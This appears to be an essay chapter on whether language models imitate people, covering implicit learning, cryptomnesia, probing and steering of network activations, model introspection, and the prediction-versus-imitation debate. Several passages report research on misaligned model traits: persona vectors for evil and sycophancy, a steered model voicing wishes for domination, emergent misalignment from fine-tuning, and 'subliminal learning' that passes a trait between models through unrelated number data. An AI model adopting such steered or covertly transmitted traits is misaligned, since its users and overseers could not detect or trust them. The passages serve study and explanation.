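An English-speaking child learning plurals hears her parents say "cats" and "dogs" while attending mostly to the animals. She tries the words herself, and her parents understand her or repeat them correctly. After thousands of such examples, she ends "cats" with an *s* sound and "dogs" with a *z* sound. English speakers use *z* after most sounds that make the vocal cords vibrate, such as the *g* in "dog", but few parents could state this rule and hardly any would think of teaching it. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", and then a drawing of two. Most children said "wugs" with a *z*. They can't have been repeating the plural from memory, because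 nobody had ever said it to them.

Arthur Reber studied this kind of learning in the laboratory from the 1960s, using strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. In a simplified version of his experiments, every correct string begins with T, continues with any number of S's or none, then has an X, and ends in either S or VV. Participants memorise strings such as TXS, TSSXS and TSXVV without knowing that there are any rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were, and asks them to judge whether new strings follow the rules too. TSXS would be correct and TSVX would not. Reber's participants did considerably better than chance, but could explain little of how they did it.

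Reber concluded that people can learn rules unconsciously. His critics think the participants knew more than they said, though not necessarily the rules he had in mind. In a 1984 study, Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the letters that made a string right or wrong, and found that these marks accounted well for their judgements. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau (1990) showed that people who had studied only pairs of letters did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. In the example above, TSVX contains the pairs SV and VX, which appear in none of the memorised strings. A participant who had noticed which letters go together could reject it without knowing the grammar. She would be aware of some features of the strings she had studied, but not of the rule that produced them.

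These learners differ from Moe, the troll who hops without ever having met a kangaroo. The child's plurals come from her parents, whom she knows well. She therefore meets the awareness condition if it requires knowing *whom* one copies, but not if it requires knowing *what* one copies. Most adult English speakers fail the second version too, because they follow many grammar rules that they couldn't state.

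A pretrained model knows less than the child about whom it copies, because it has never met the people whose writing it learned from. The difference in how well they know which patterns they copy is smaller than it may appear. A model can pick up the use of the semicolon from human text without any explicit rule, as human writers also do. Anyone who says that the child copies her parents while the model copies nobody therefore has to argue from the child's acquaintance with particular people, or her experience of them, and not just from the model's unawareness of the patterns it reproduces.

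### Copying without knowing whom

People also sometimes copy without realizing it. In experiments published in 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own items and to think of others that nobody had named. Despite instructions to avoid it, people sometimes claimed another person's item as their own or offered as new one that someone in the group had already named.

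Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Not every repetition is cryptomnesia. Someone who offers "violin" as a new instrument may have forgotten hearing it and thought of it independently, since it is an obvious answer. To show that people copied one another, an experimenter has to find that they repeat one another more often than they would by guessing independently.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the lawsuit over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" (1970). The publisher Bright Tunes sued because the melody closely resembled that of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Both songs repeat one short phrase several times and then another, and they share a small ornamental note in the same place. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), Judge Richard Owen decided that Harrison had not copied the song deliberately, but had still infringed its copyright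 under American law. He thought that Harrison, while trying out phrases, had settled on a combination that he subconsciously knew to be successful.

The judge could not observe Harrison's subconscious, so he inferred the copying from the closeness of the melodies and from the fact that Harrison had known the earlier song. A court may also have practical reasons for disregarding awareness, since otherwise any songwriter could avoid liability by claiming to have forgotten. But the judge's explanation is psychologically plausible. Harrison knew his melody note by note but, if the judge was right, didn't realise where he had got it, whereas the child knows whom she learned from but not what the rule is.

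People readily say that Harrison copied the Chiffons' song, but few would say that he mimicked the Chiffons. One possible explanation is that mimicry requires awareness and copying doesn't. Another is that "mimic" usually applies to a person's manner, and Harrison didn't sing like the Chiffons. A singer who had unknowingly picked up their phrasing would be a better test, and "mimic" would fit her as well as it fits someone who unconsciously copies a shrug.

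### Children and language models

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compare people directly with language models. They use "imitation" for passing on knowledge or skills that others already have, and "innovation" for producing new knowledge through contact with the world. They consider language models highly efficient at imitation, and recommend thinking of the models less as individual agents than as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that gives people access to what others have written.

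To test this, they described everyday problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The options were a plant pot, which would help; a coffee lid, which people associate with mug sleeves but which wouldn't help; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. In a separate part of the test, participants only had to say which object went best with a mug sleeve, and the right answer was the lid.

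| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% correct | 85.2% correct |
| 30 adults | 84.9% correct | 95.7% correct |

Yiu and colleagues gave the same questions to five language models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. The models were almost as good as people at saying which objects went together, but they were much worse at choosing an object that would solve the problem and tended to pick the coffee lid instead.

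A second line of research used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out how the machine operated by trying different blocks. The researchers then gave several language models a written description of what the children had done and seen, and asked which blocks were blickets, but the models did poorly. They had not chosen the experiments, which may matter because a child can try the block she is unsure about.

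All of these models are now long out of date, so their failures don't show what current models can do. A more lasting problem is how to interpret a success. Yiu and colleagues suggest that if a model trained on text can reproduce an ability, that ability can be acquired through imitation. By that reasoning, if a later model chose the plant pot, it would show that people can learn to solve such problems from language alone, not that the model had innovated. That may be correct in some cases. But if we draw the same conclusion whatever the model does, "imitation" means "whatever a model learns from text", and we can no longer use the test to find out whether the model is an imitator in any other sense.

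The label for the easier task is also questionable. A child who says that a coffee lid goes with a mug sleeve is reporting an association, not copying anyone in the room. She may have learned the association from adults or from seeing the two objects together in a café. The study is better evidence of how associating objects differs from reasoning about their uses than of how copying differs from originality.

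### Are people stochastic parrots too?

In December 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers. The remark has some appeal, given how much people copy unknowingly. Mollema and Wachter (2025), in *i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u*, argue that such descriptions are misleading "double metaphors". Computer scientists first borrowed words such as "memory" and "learning" from human psychology to describe machines, and people now use the resulting picture of machines to describe human psychology. It is then easy to mistake that picture for the human mind itself. Mollema and Wachter accept that deliberately revising our concepts in the light of AI could be worthwhile.

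Capraro (2026) uses the term *LLMorphism* for the "biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". People used to take fluent language as a sign of a human mind, and he thinks that now that language models are fluent, people may conclude that human minds work like language models. The conclusion doesn't follow, because two systems can produce similar sentences by different processes. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but he objects to treating these partial similarities as a general theory of thought, one that leaves out bodies, emotions and responsibility for what one says.

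He worries that the belief could make workers seem more replaceable, or lead doctors to pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look. As he says, these are hypotheses, and there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

Even if Capraro is right that similar output doesn't show that two processes are alike, it doesn't show that they are different either. People have bodies and obligations that language models lack, but that doesn't settle whether a person finds the next word in a sentence in a similar way to a model. The experiments on foot shaking, letter strings and forgotten sources don't settle it either, because they show that people copy without full awareness but provide very little evidence about how people produce sentences.

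The comparison with people is more useful against the argument that a language model can't understand what it produces because it doesn't know it is copying. If Judge Owen was right, Harrison didn't know he was copying "He's So Fine", yet he understood a great deal about songwriting.

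## What does a language model represent of the people it learned from?

The argument that trained systems are not mimics relies on the premise that they never internally represent a person or anything a person wrote. Researchers can partly test this premise because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them while it runs. The results differ across the four grades of awareness.

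### Reading information out of a network

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations change. To find out whether they carry a particular piece of information, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

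p(c) = exp(w_c · a) / Σ exp(w_k · a)

Here a is the list of activations, w_c holds the probe's weights for answer c, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The researcher adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, using cases where she knows the right answer. She then tests the probe on new cases.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a small language model that predicted moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip the discs they trap between their own. The model was trained on 20 million games written as lists of squares, without being given the rules or shown a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. A second model, trained without any games that began on one particular square of the four possible opening squares, had an error rate of 0.02 percent, so the first model had not simply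 memorised the games.

A probe with one extra layer could tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7 percent at the network's best layer. On a network with random weights, the error rate was about 26 percent. This comparison is needed because a probe might compute part of the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations.

A probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. To count as a representation, the information must also play a part in producing the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until the probe's output was a different board, for example one with a black disc in place of a white one. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per case after the edit, compared with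 2.68 without it. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which cannot have appeared in the training data.

Linear probes did badly on this model, with error rates above 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they succeed when trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board from seven language models with up to 99 percent accuracy.

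The Othello results show that training by prediction can produce more than a record of which tokens tend to follow which. But a board position is not the meaning of a sentence, and Gilestro grants that a model may develop such states only because they help it predict, which falls short of understanding.

### From the board to the player

The Othello experiment used random games, so the network had no human players to learn about. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million chess games that people had played online. The larger network has 50 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and received each game as a string of characters. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent on a network with random weights. Karvonen also deleted a piece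 from the network's internal representation of the board, without changing the list of moves in its input. With this edit, 92 percent of the network's next moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41 percent without the edit.

Karvonen also tested whether the network represented the players' skill. The network never received their Elo ratings, a standard measure of chess strength, but a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on the random network. Strong and weak players make different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next move.

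To see whether the network used this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. He then added the difference to the network's activations while it played:

new activations = old activations + α × (strong average − weak average)

The number α sets the strength of the change. In ordinary games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, adding the difference raised the network's win rate only slightly, from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9 percent. But when each game began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like those of poor players, so the network predicts the moves that poor players would make next.

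The chess network therefore represents something about the people it learned from, even in the stricter sense that requires the network to use what it represents. It could do this without representing them as people, because a quantity that rises after good moves and falls after bad ones would be enough.

### Writers, traits and characters

Prose also reveals a good deal about its writer. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) trained a separate probe for each user to distinguish the user's own texts from neutral texts that a model had written in response to the same inputs. The probes separated the two well, especially in the later layers. But because a model wrote all the comparison texts, the probes may partly have detected differences between human and machine writing rather than differences between one person's writing and another's.

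Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied that difference in German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Probes of six open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) distinguished human texts from AI texts well, as did simple classifiers that used only short runs of words. When Laubrock asked the models themselves, their answers did not reflect the difference and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In a pilot study with commercial models, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7 percent of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 percent.

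Laubrock measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text with a statistic from psychology:

d′ = z(share of AI texts called AI) − z(share of human texts called AI)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A judge who says "AI" for 63 percent of AI texts and 50 percent of human texts has a d′ of about 0.34. On average, post-training lowered the models' d′ by 0.34, which would reduce that judge to guessing. But post-training improved several models' answers about whether statements containing "not" were true, and their activations had already carried that information. So a probe can find a fact about a text's author that the model does not use when asked about it.

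Other researchers look for personality traits, using much the same subtraction as Karvonen. They prompt a model to display a trait and then to suppress it, and take the difference between the average activations, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a persona vector. In 2025 Chen and colleagues extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make things up). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predicted how further training on a narrow task would change a model's personality, and adding or subtracting them could produce or suppress the change. A model pushed strongly enough towards "evil" will say that it wishes for domination.

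These traits begin to form before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors change throughout pretraining, most of all early on. It also sorted a model's evil responses by psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: using harm as a means, reacting to wounded pride, acting on ideals, and enjoying cruelty. Few responses came from wounded pride or ideals. Many real wrongdoers feel insulted or believe they are right, so the vector may reflect the villains people write about more than people who do harm. This is only a guess, but a model trained on text has certainly learned from fictional people as well as real ones. The assistant's default manner may have similar sources, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a direction in the activations that appears to draw on character archetypes.

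If awareness only requires carrying information about the original, trained systems have it. They carry information about people's skill at play, writing and sorts of character, and the systems use at least some of it.

### Does the model have something to match?

The chess network's estimate of skill is like a painter's target in that it represents a fact about the players and the network's moves conform to it. A painter also corrects her copy against the target, but nothing in Karvonen's experiment suggests that the network checks its moves against its estimate. The estimate is simply one of the causes of the moves, just as a larger setting on a knitting machine produces a larger jumper without the machine measuring it against anybody. Persona vectors also influence the output, and they represent kinds of people rather than a particular person.

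To match something, a system has to keep a representation of it active while doing something else. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can do this on request. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, asked the company's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activations represented the concept of aquariums during the sentence, though less strongly if he had told them not to think about it. The sentence did not have to resemble an aquarium, so the experiment shows only that models can do one thing that matching requires.

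A better case to study would be the assistant that receives a grandfather's letters and writes another in his style. A researcher could find the activations that carry the grandfather's style, replace them with activations from another man's letters, and ask the assistant to revise its draft. If the revisions moved towards the other man's style, the assistant would be using those activations as a target. None of the experiments described here does this, so we don't know whether an assistant in use represents a writer as something to match. There is also no good evidence that the model represents any writer as a target during pretraining.

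### Can a model report what it has learned?

Access requires more than a target, because a copier might use a target without being able to tell that it is. Researchers have come closest to testing for access by checking whether a model can describe habits it acquired in training.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. One set contained risky economic choices, and another contained code with security flaws. Afterwards the models could often describe the behaviour. A model trained on the flawed code generated the sentence "The code I write is insecure."

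In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model behave badly in general. The resulting models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself. After further training reversed the bad behaviour, they rated themselves as less harmful.

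Such self-descriptions are unreliable, as *Introspection Adapters* (2026) points out, and they may not involve any self-examination. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a single vector to the activations can be enough to produce them. One vector might make a model both choose gambles and call itself "bold" more often. The description would then be true, but it would come from the same vector as the gambling rather than from the model examining its own behavior.

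*Looking Inward* (2024) used a more demanding test, training models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could after training on the same data, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, argues that what models say about themselves is largely generic. It also found that training a model to predict its behaviour changes that behaviour, so the model can predict its old behaviour well and still be wrong about how it behaves now.

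Even a perfectly reliable self-description might not show that a model can detect its own copying. A model's statement that its code is insecure describes a habit but not where the habit came from. The judge in the "My Sweet Lord" case found that George Harrison had similarly copied an earlier song without realizing it.

### Injected concepts

A model may also have learned its statements about itself from human text. To address this problem, Lindsey put a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

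He first recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The resulting vector represented dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Meanwhile he added the vector to the activations, which worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so that it could not have inferred the thought from its own answer. It also had to identify the concept correctly.

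Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials with the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, still far below 20 percent. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so the result doesn't come from a general tendency to agree. Models that had only been pretrained performed poorly and often claimed to detect thoughts that Lindsey hadn't injected.

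In one failed trial, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied having any injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had influenced its answer, but the model did not report it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to copying because it concerned the source of a word. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations, and not only the text, to decide whether the word was its own. People fail at a similar task when they claim somebody else's idea as their own in a memory experiment. But Lindsey tested only a word from a few moments earlier, not whether a model can trace a habit to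 the texts it learned from.

Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and thinks the mechanism behind it could be shallow. He did not directly show that the models represent a thought *as* a thought, rather than just tending to talk about its subject.

### Copying without being able to report it

A language model can report only a small part of what goes on inside it. This is the main finding of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2026. To find the reportable part, they measured how a small change in the activations at each layer would affect the network's final state, from which it computes the next token. They averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts:

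J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

When J is applied to a set of activations, it gives a list of the words that those activations generally dispose the model to say, now or later. Averaging across contexts leaves out effects that occur in only one. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that J picks out the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in any layer.

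In one experiment directly relevant to copying, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The process that matched the language of the text evidently did not depend on the representation that the model used to report the language. Somewhat similarly, the students in the face-rubbing experiment could copy a mannerism that they didn't remember seeing.

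The same may be true of much else that a model copies. Anthropic says that Claude can still write fluently and grammatically without its J-space, but loses its higher-order functions. A model can also explain itself incorrectly, for example by describing one method of adding numbers after using another. The method for finding the J-space only picks up concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a habit such as using long subordinate clauses.

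Post-training changes the J-space too. The J-space already supports reasoning in a pretrained model, but it contains an assistant's reactions to a user's message, such as concern about safety, while the model is still reading only after post-training. This fits Lindsey's finding that pretrained models did badly at detecting injected concepts. Whatever access an assistant has to its own states seems to depend on post-training as well as on learning to predict human text.

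### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a case in which a model copies a trait from material that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
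3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. In the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this removed between 23 and 38 percent of the answers.
4. The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researcher asks the student for its favourite animal.

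The student sometimes says "cat" much more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a control student learns from numbers written by a model without the preference, to rule out the possibility that training on any numbers would have the same effect.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation, similar to a proof they gave, shows why a shared base could matter. Suppose the teacher starts from the same weights as the student and then changes them by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the number task change by roughly GΔ, where G records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards those outputs, reducing the squared difference, its weights change by ηGᵀGΔ, where η is the size of the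 step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · ηGᵀGΔ = η‖GΔ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, and they usually move closer, even though the task has nothing to do with cats. A student with a different base has a different G, so the guarantee no longer holds. Real training takes many steps and uses filtered samples of the teacher's output, so the calculation helps explain the effect but doesn't prove that it must occur.

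Later experiments have reproduced subliminal learning but found it fragile. Nief and colleagues used a common method of fine-tuning, LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow grids of numbers, and their width r, the rank, limits how complex the addition can be. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was 8.9 percent before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it was 20.8 percent at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way. It also largely disappeared when the test left out the student's standard opening instruction, which names it as Qwen, with the share at rank 32 falling from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. The researchers found no effect in Llama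 3.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original results with GPT models also depend on LoRA.

Other studies suggest the effect isn't limited to one set-up. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and found that two of five preferences were passed on strongly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained chains of models on one another's output, and found that when the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the chain. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect grew stronger over pretraining as the first number in the teacher's answers became more predictable. This suggests that a teacher's preference may slightly skew its choice of numbers, and that the student picks up the preference along with the skew.

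The student can report its new preference, since it names the animal when asked. But its training material doesn't contain anything about animals or a teacher, so it has no obvious way to discover where the preference came from. It has copied the teacher in the broadest sense, but there is no sign that it represents the teacher as something to match or has access to the fact that it copied.

Models therefore have some access to their current states and acquired habits, though it is patchy. None of these experiments shows that a model can detect that it is copying people, as opposed to repeating that it learned from human text.

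### Conscious experience

These experiments do not test whether a language model experiences anything, because even a model that detected every injected concept might have no experiences. Lindsey sets the question aside, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it.

The results bear on consciousness only when combined with a theory of it. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that most processes in the brain run without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can draw on. They believe that being conscious of something is nothing more than this, so a machine could in principle achieve it. They see close parallels between the J-space and the human workspace, but they advise caution. A language model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and it largely lacks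 the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain. A philosopher who thinks that experience involves more than making information available would not be persuaded that the model is conscious, even if the parallel were exact.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's warning about mimics applies less directly to the J-space. They distrust humanlike behaviour in a system that learned it from humans, but human writing contains no J-space for a model to copy, and the developers did not train for one. For someone who accepts the workspace theory, the J-space is therefore better evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's statement that it is conscious.

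## Is predicting human text the same as imitating humans?

The chess network's estimate of a player's skill helped it predict that player's next move. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) thinks "imitate" is the wrong word for what this kind of training demands, though it seems a natural way to describe the chess network. He was answering people who reason that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. "GPT" is OpenAI's name for its language models, but his argument applies to any model trained by next-token prediction.

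Predicting a human text can require more ability than its author had, because a text often contains more than its author could have worked out. A scientist learns the result of an experiment by running it, but a model predicting that result from the earlier parts of her paper would have to work out how the experiment would go. A model likewise has to predict events that a reporter only had to find out about. A model also has a fixed number of computing steps for each token, even when the author spent hours on the page.

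Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human. A man who is asked to make up some words and says "mongo" has succeeded, because whatever he says counts as a human's made-up word. A predictor would need an extraordinary amount of information about him to give "mongo" a probability of 20 percent beforehand.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if models predicted human text by thinking the way humans do, because predicting the text is a different task from being human, and a harder one. He compares a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict his mistakes. She makes those mistakes when she plays him, but that doesn't mean she is as error-prone as he is.

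### A factoring example

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Suppose a writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model predicting what comes after "8633 =" needs to find the factors.

The effect on the loss is easy to calculate if each number is a single token and the writer always uses two-digit primes, of which there are 21, and puts the smaller one first.

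| What the model can do | Probability of "89" | Probability of "97" | Loss on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the writer uses two-digit primes | 1/21 | 1/21 | 6.09 |
| Can also divide 8633 by 89 once "89" has appeared | 1/21 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Can also rule out primes that are too small | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Can factor 8633 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third model rules out factors below 89, because even 83 × 97 is only 8051. Each improvement in arithmetic reduces the loss, although the writer didn't need any of these methods.

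Someone who only wanted to add a convincing line to a list of numbers and their prime factors could pick 67 and 71, multiply them and write "4757 = 67 × 71". Yudkowsky therefore contrasts next-token prediction with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real ones. The line about 4757 would pass that test, and producing it takes no factoring.

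The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented that the contrast depends on letting the system choose its own text. If it had to complete "8633 =" in a way that the second network would accept, the task would be even harder than next-token prediction. The important difference is therefore between continuing a particular text and producing another text of the same kind. Imitating a writer usually means the latter. For example, a good parody of Jane Austen doesn't have to contain the next sentence she would have written.

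In the example, training rewards a model for factoring the product of two primes, but the model may still fail to learn how. Nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the primes are each hundreds of digits long, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it.

### How well do people predict text?

If predicting text is harder than writing it, people who write well might still be poor predictors. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models that are now very old. Earlier estimates put people ahead of models, but one widely cited figure came from extending a curve far beyond the data.

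In the first experiment, 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time. They guessed the next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the next one. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth as many weights, also beat all 60 people. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

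The players may have been at a disadvantage because people aren't used to working with tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, and they couldn't tell how much of the change was due to that and how much to tokens being awkward.

Guessing the likeliest token isn't quite what models train to do, because the loss depends on the probability they assign to the true one. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment asked 54 people to compare two tokens at a time. If r(x, y) is how many times likelier a person thinks token x is than the true token y, then the probability that the person gives to y is

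h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every token, including y itself. If there were only three possible tokens, and the person thought each of the other two half as likely as y, the sum would be 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 and h(y) would be ½. To avoid asking about the whole vocabulary, the researchers used a small GPT-2 model to choose likely alternatives and corrected for this choice in the calculation.

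People again did worse than the small models, but this result is less certain because it covers only 120 positions in the text and the calculation assumes everyone has the same probabilities in mind. People also had to choose from 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring confusing. Their poor score is probably due in part to trouble expressing probabilities rather than predicting words.

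People could nonetheless write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A model must also learn details that hardly affect coherence, such as whether a particular writer prefers "while" or "whilst".

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that compare a model's probabilities with how long people take to read each word. People read predictable words faster, and for years the models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From around 2022, better predictors began to match reading times less well.

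Researchers have attributed differences between models' predictions and people's to memory. Many readers asked to complete a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born would not think of Tupelo, but a large model would. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also retain everything in the text they are processing. When a passage repeats, a model may give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them much less accurately. People also slow down at sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, far more than the models' probabilities would suggest.

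Some of this evidence is correlational, and similar scores can come from different processes. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that models that correlated similarly with human guesses still differed from people, and from one another, in important ways. But the reading studies do support part of Yudkowsky's argument. Pretraining fits a model to what writers wrote, and the person who wrote about Elvis knew where he was born. As the model gets better at matching writers, it can become less like readers.

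### Is the task harder than being human?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, replying to Yudkowsky's post, agreed that next-token prediction doesn't limit a model to human ability, but he thought the comparison with being human was wrong. Like Astral Codex Ten, he relied on the theory that human brains learn by predicting signals from the senses. He argued that predicting those signals perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. For example, a friend of his had analysed data from a particle collider, and a brain could predict everything on that friend's screen only if it could predict the collisions. In practice, people and models both predict imperfectly, with limited resources. According to Kulveit, they differ in what they predict and in what their brains or networks can do, and calling one task harder explains neither difference.

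*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* sets out this parallel term by term, matching the next token in the training data to sensory input. But there is at least one large difference. Kulveit concludes in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. A toddler who says "more" and gets more milk learns something about the word's effect. A model can't learn this way in pretraining, because it never says anything to anyone. An agent that runs code and reads the error message does have part of this loop.

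A hard task also doesn't make the system attempting it capable. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit offers readers a million dollars to solve a famous open problem in mathematics within five minutes, and doubts that the offer has made them smarter. Christiano imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games has done no better than chance. Similarly, training rewards the model in the first row of the factoring table for factoring, but the model has only learned what the writer's numbers look like.

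Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to do the training task. That is true, and it is all he needs to refute the claim that models can't exceed the people who wrote their training text, but it doesn't establish that models think differently from people. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly complained that the title describes the models, while the argument is about their training task.

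Kulveit's point about errors is especially relevant to imitation. Random slips are almost impossible to predict, but the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake may be to carry out the process that produces it. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column works out 52 − 17 as 45, because 5 − 1 is 4 and 7 − 2 is 5. A model that predicted her answers by applying the same faulty rule would be imitating her in a fairly strict sense, since it would be copying how she subtracts as well as her results.

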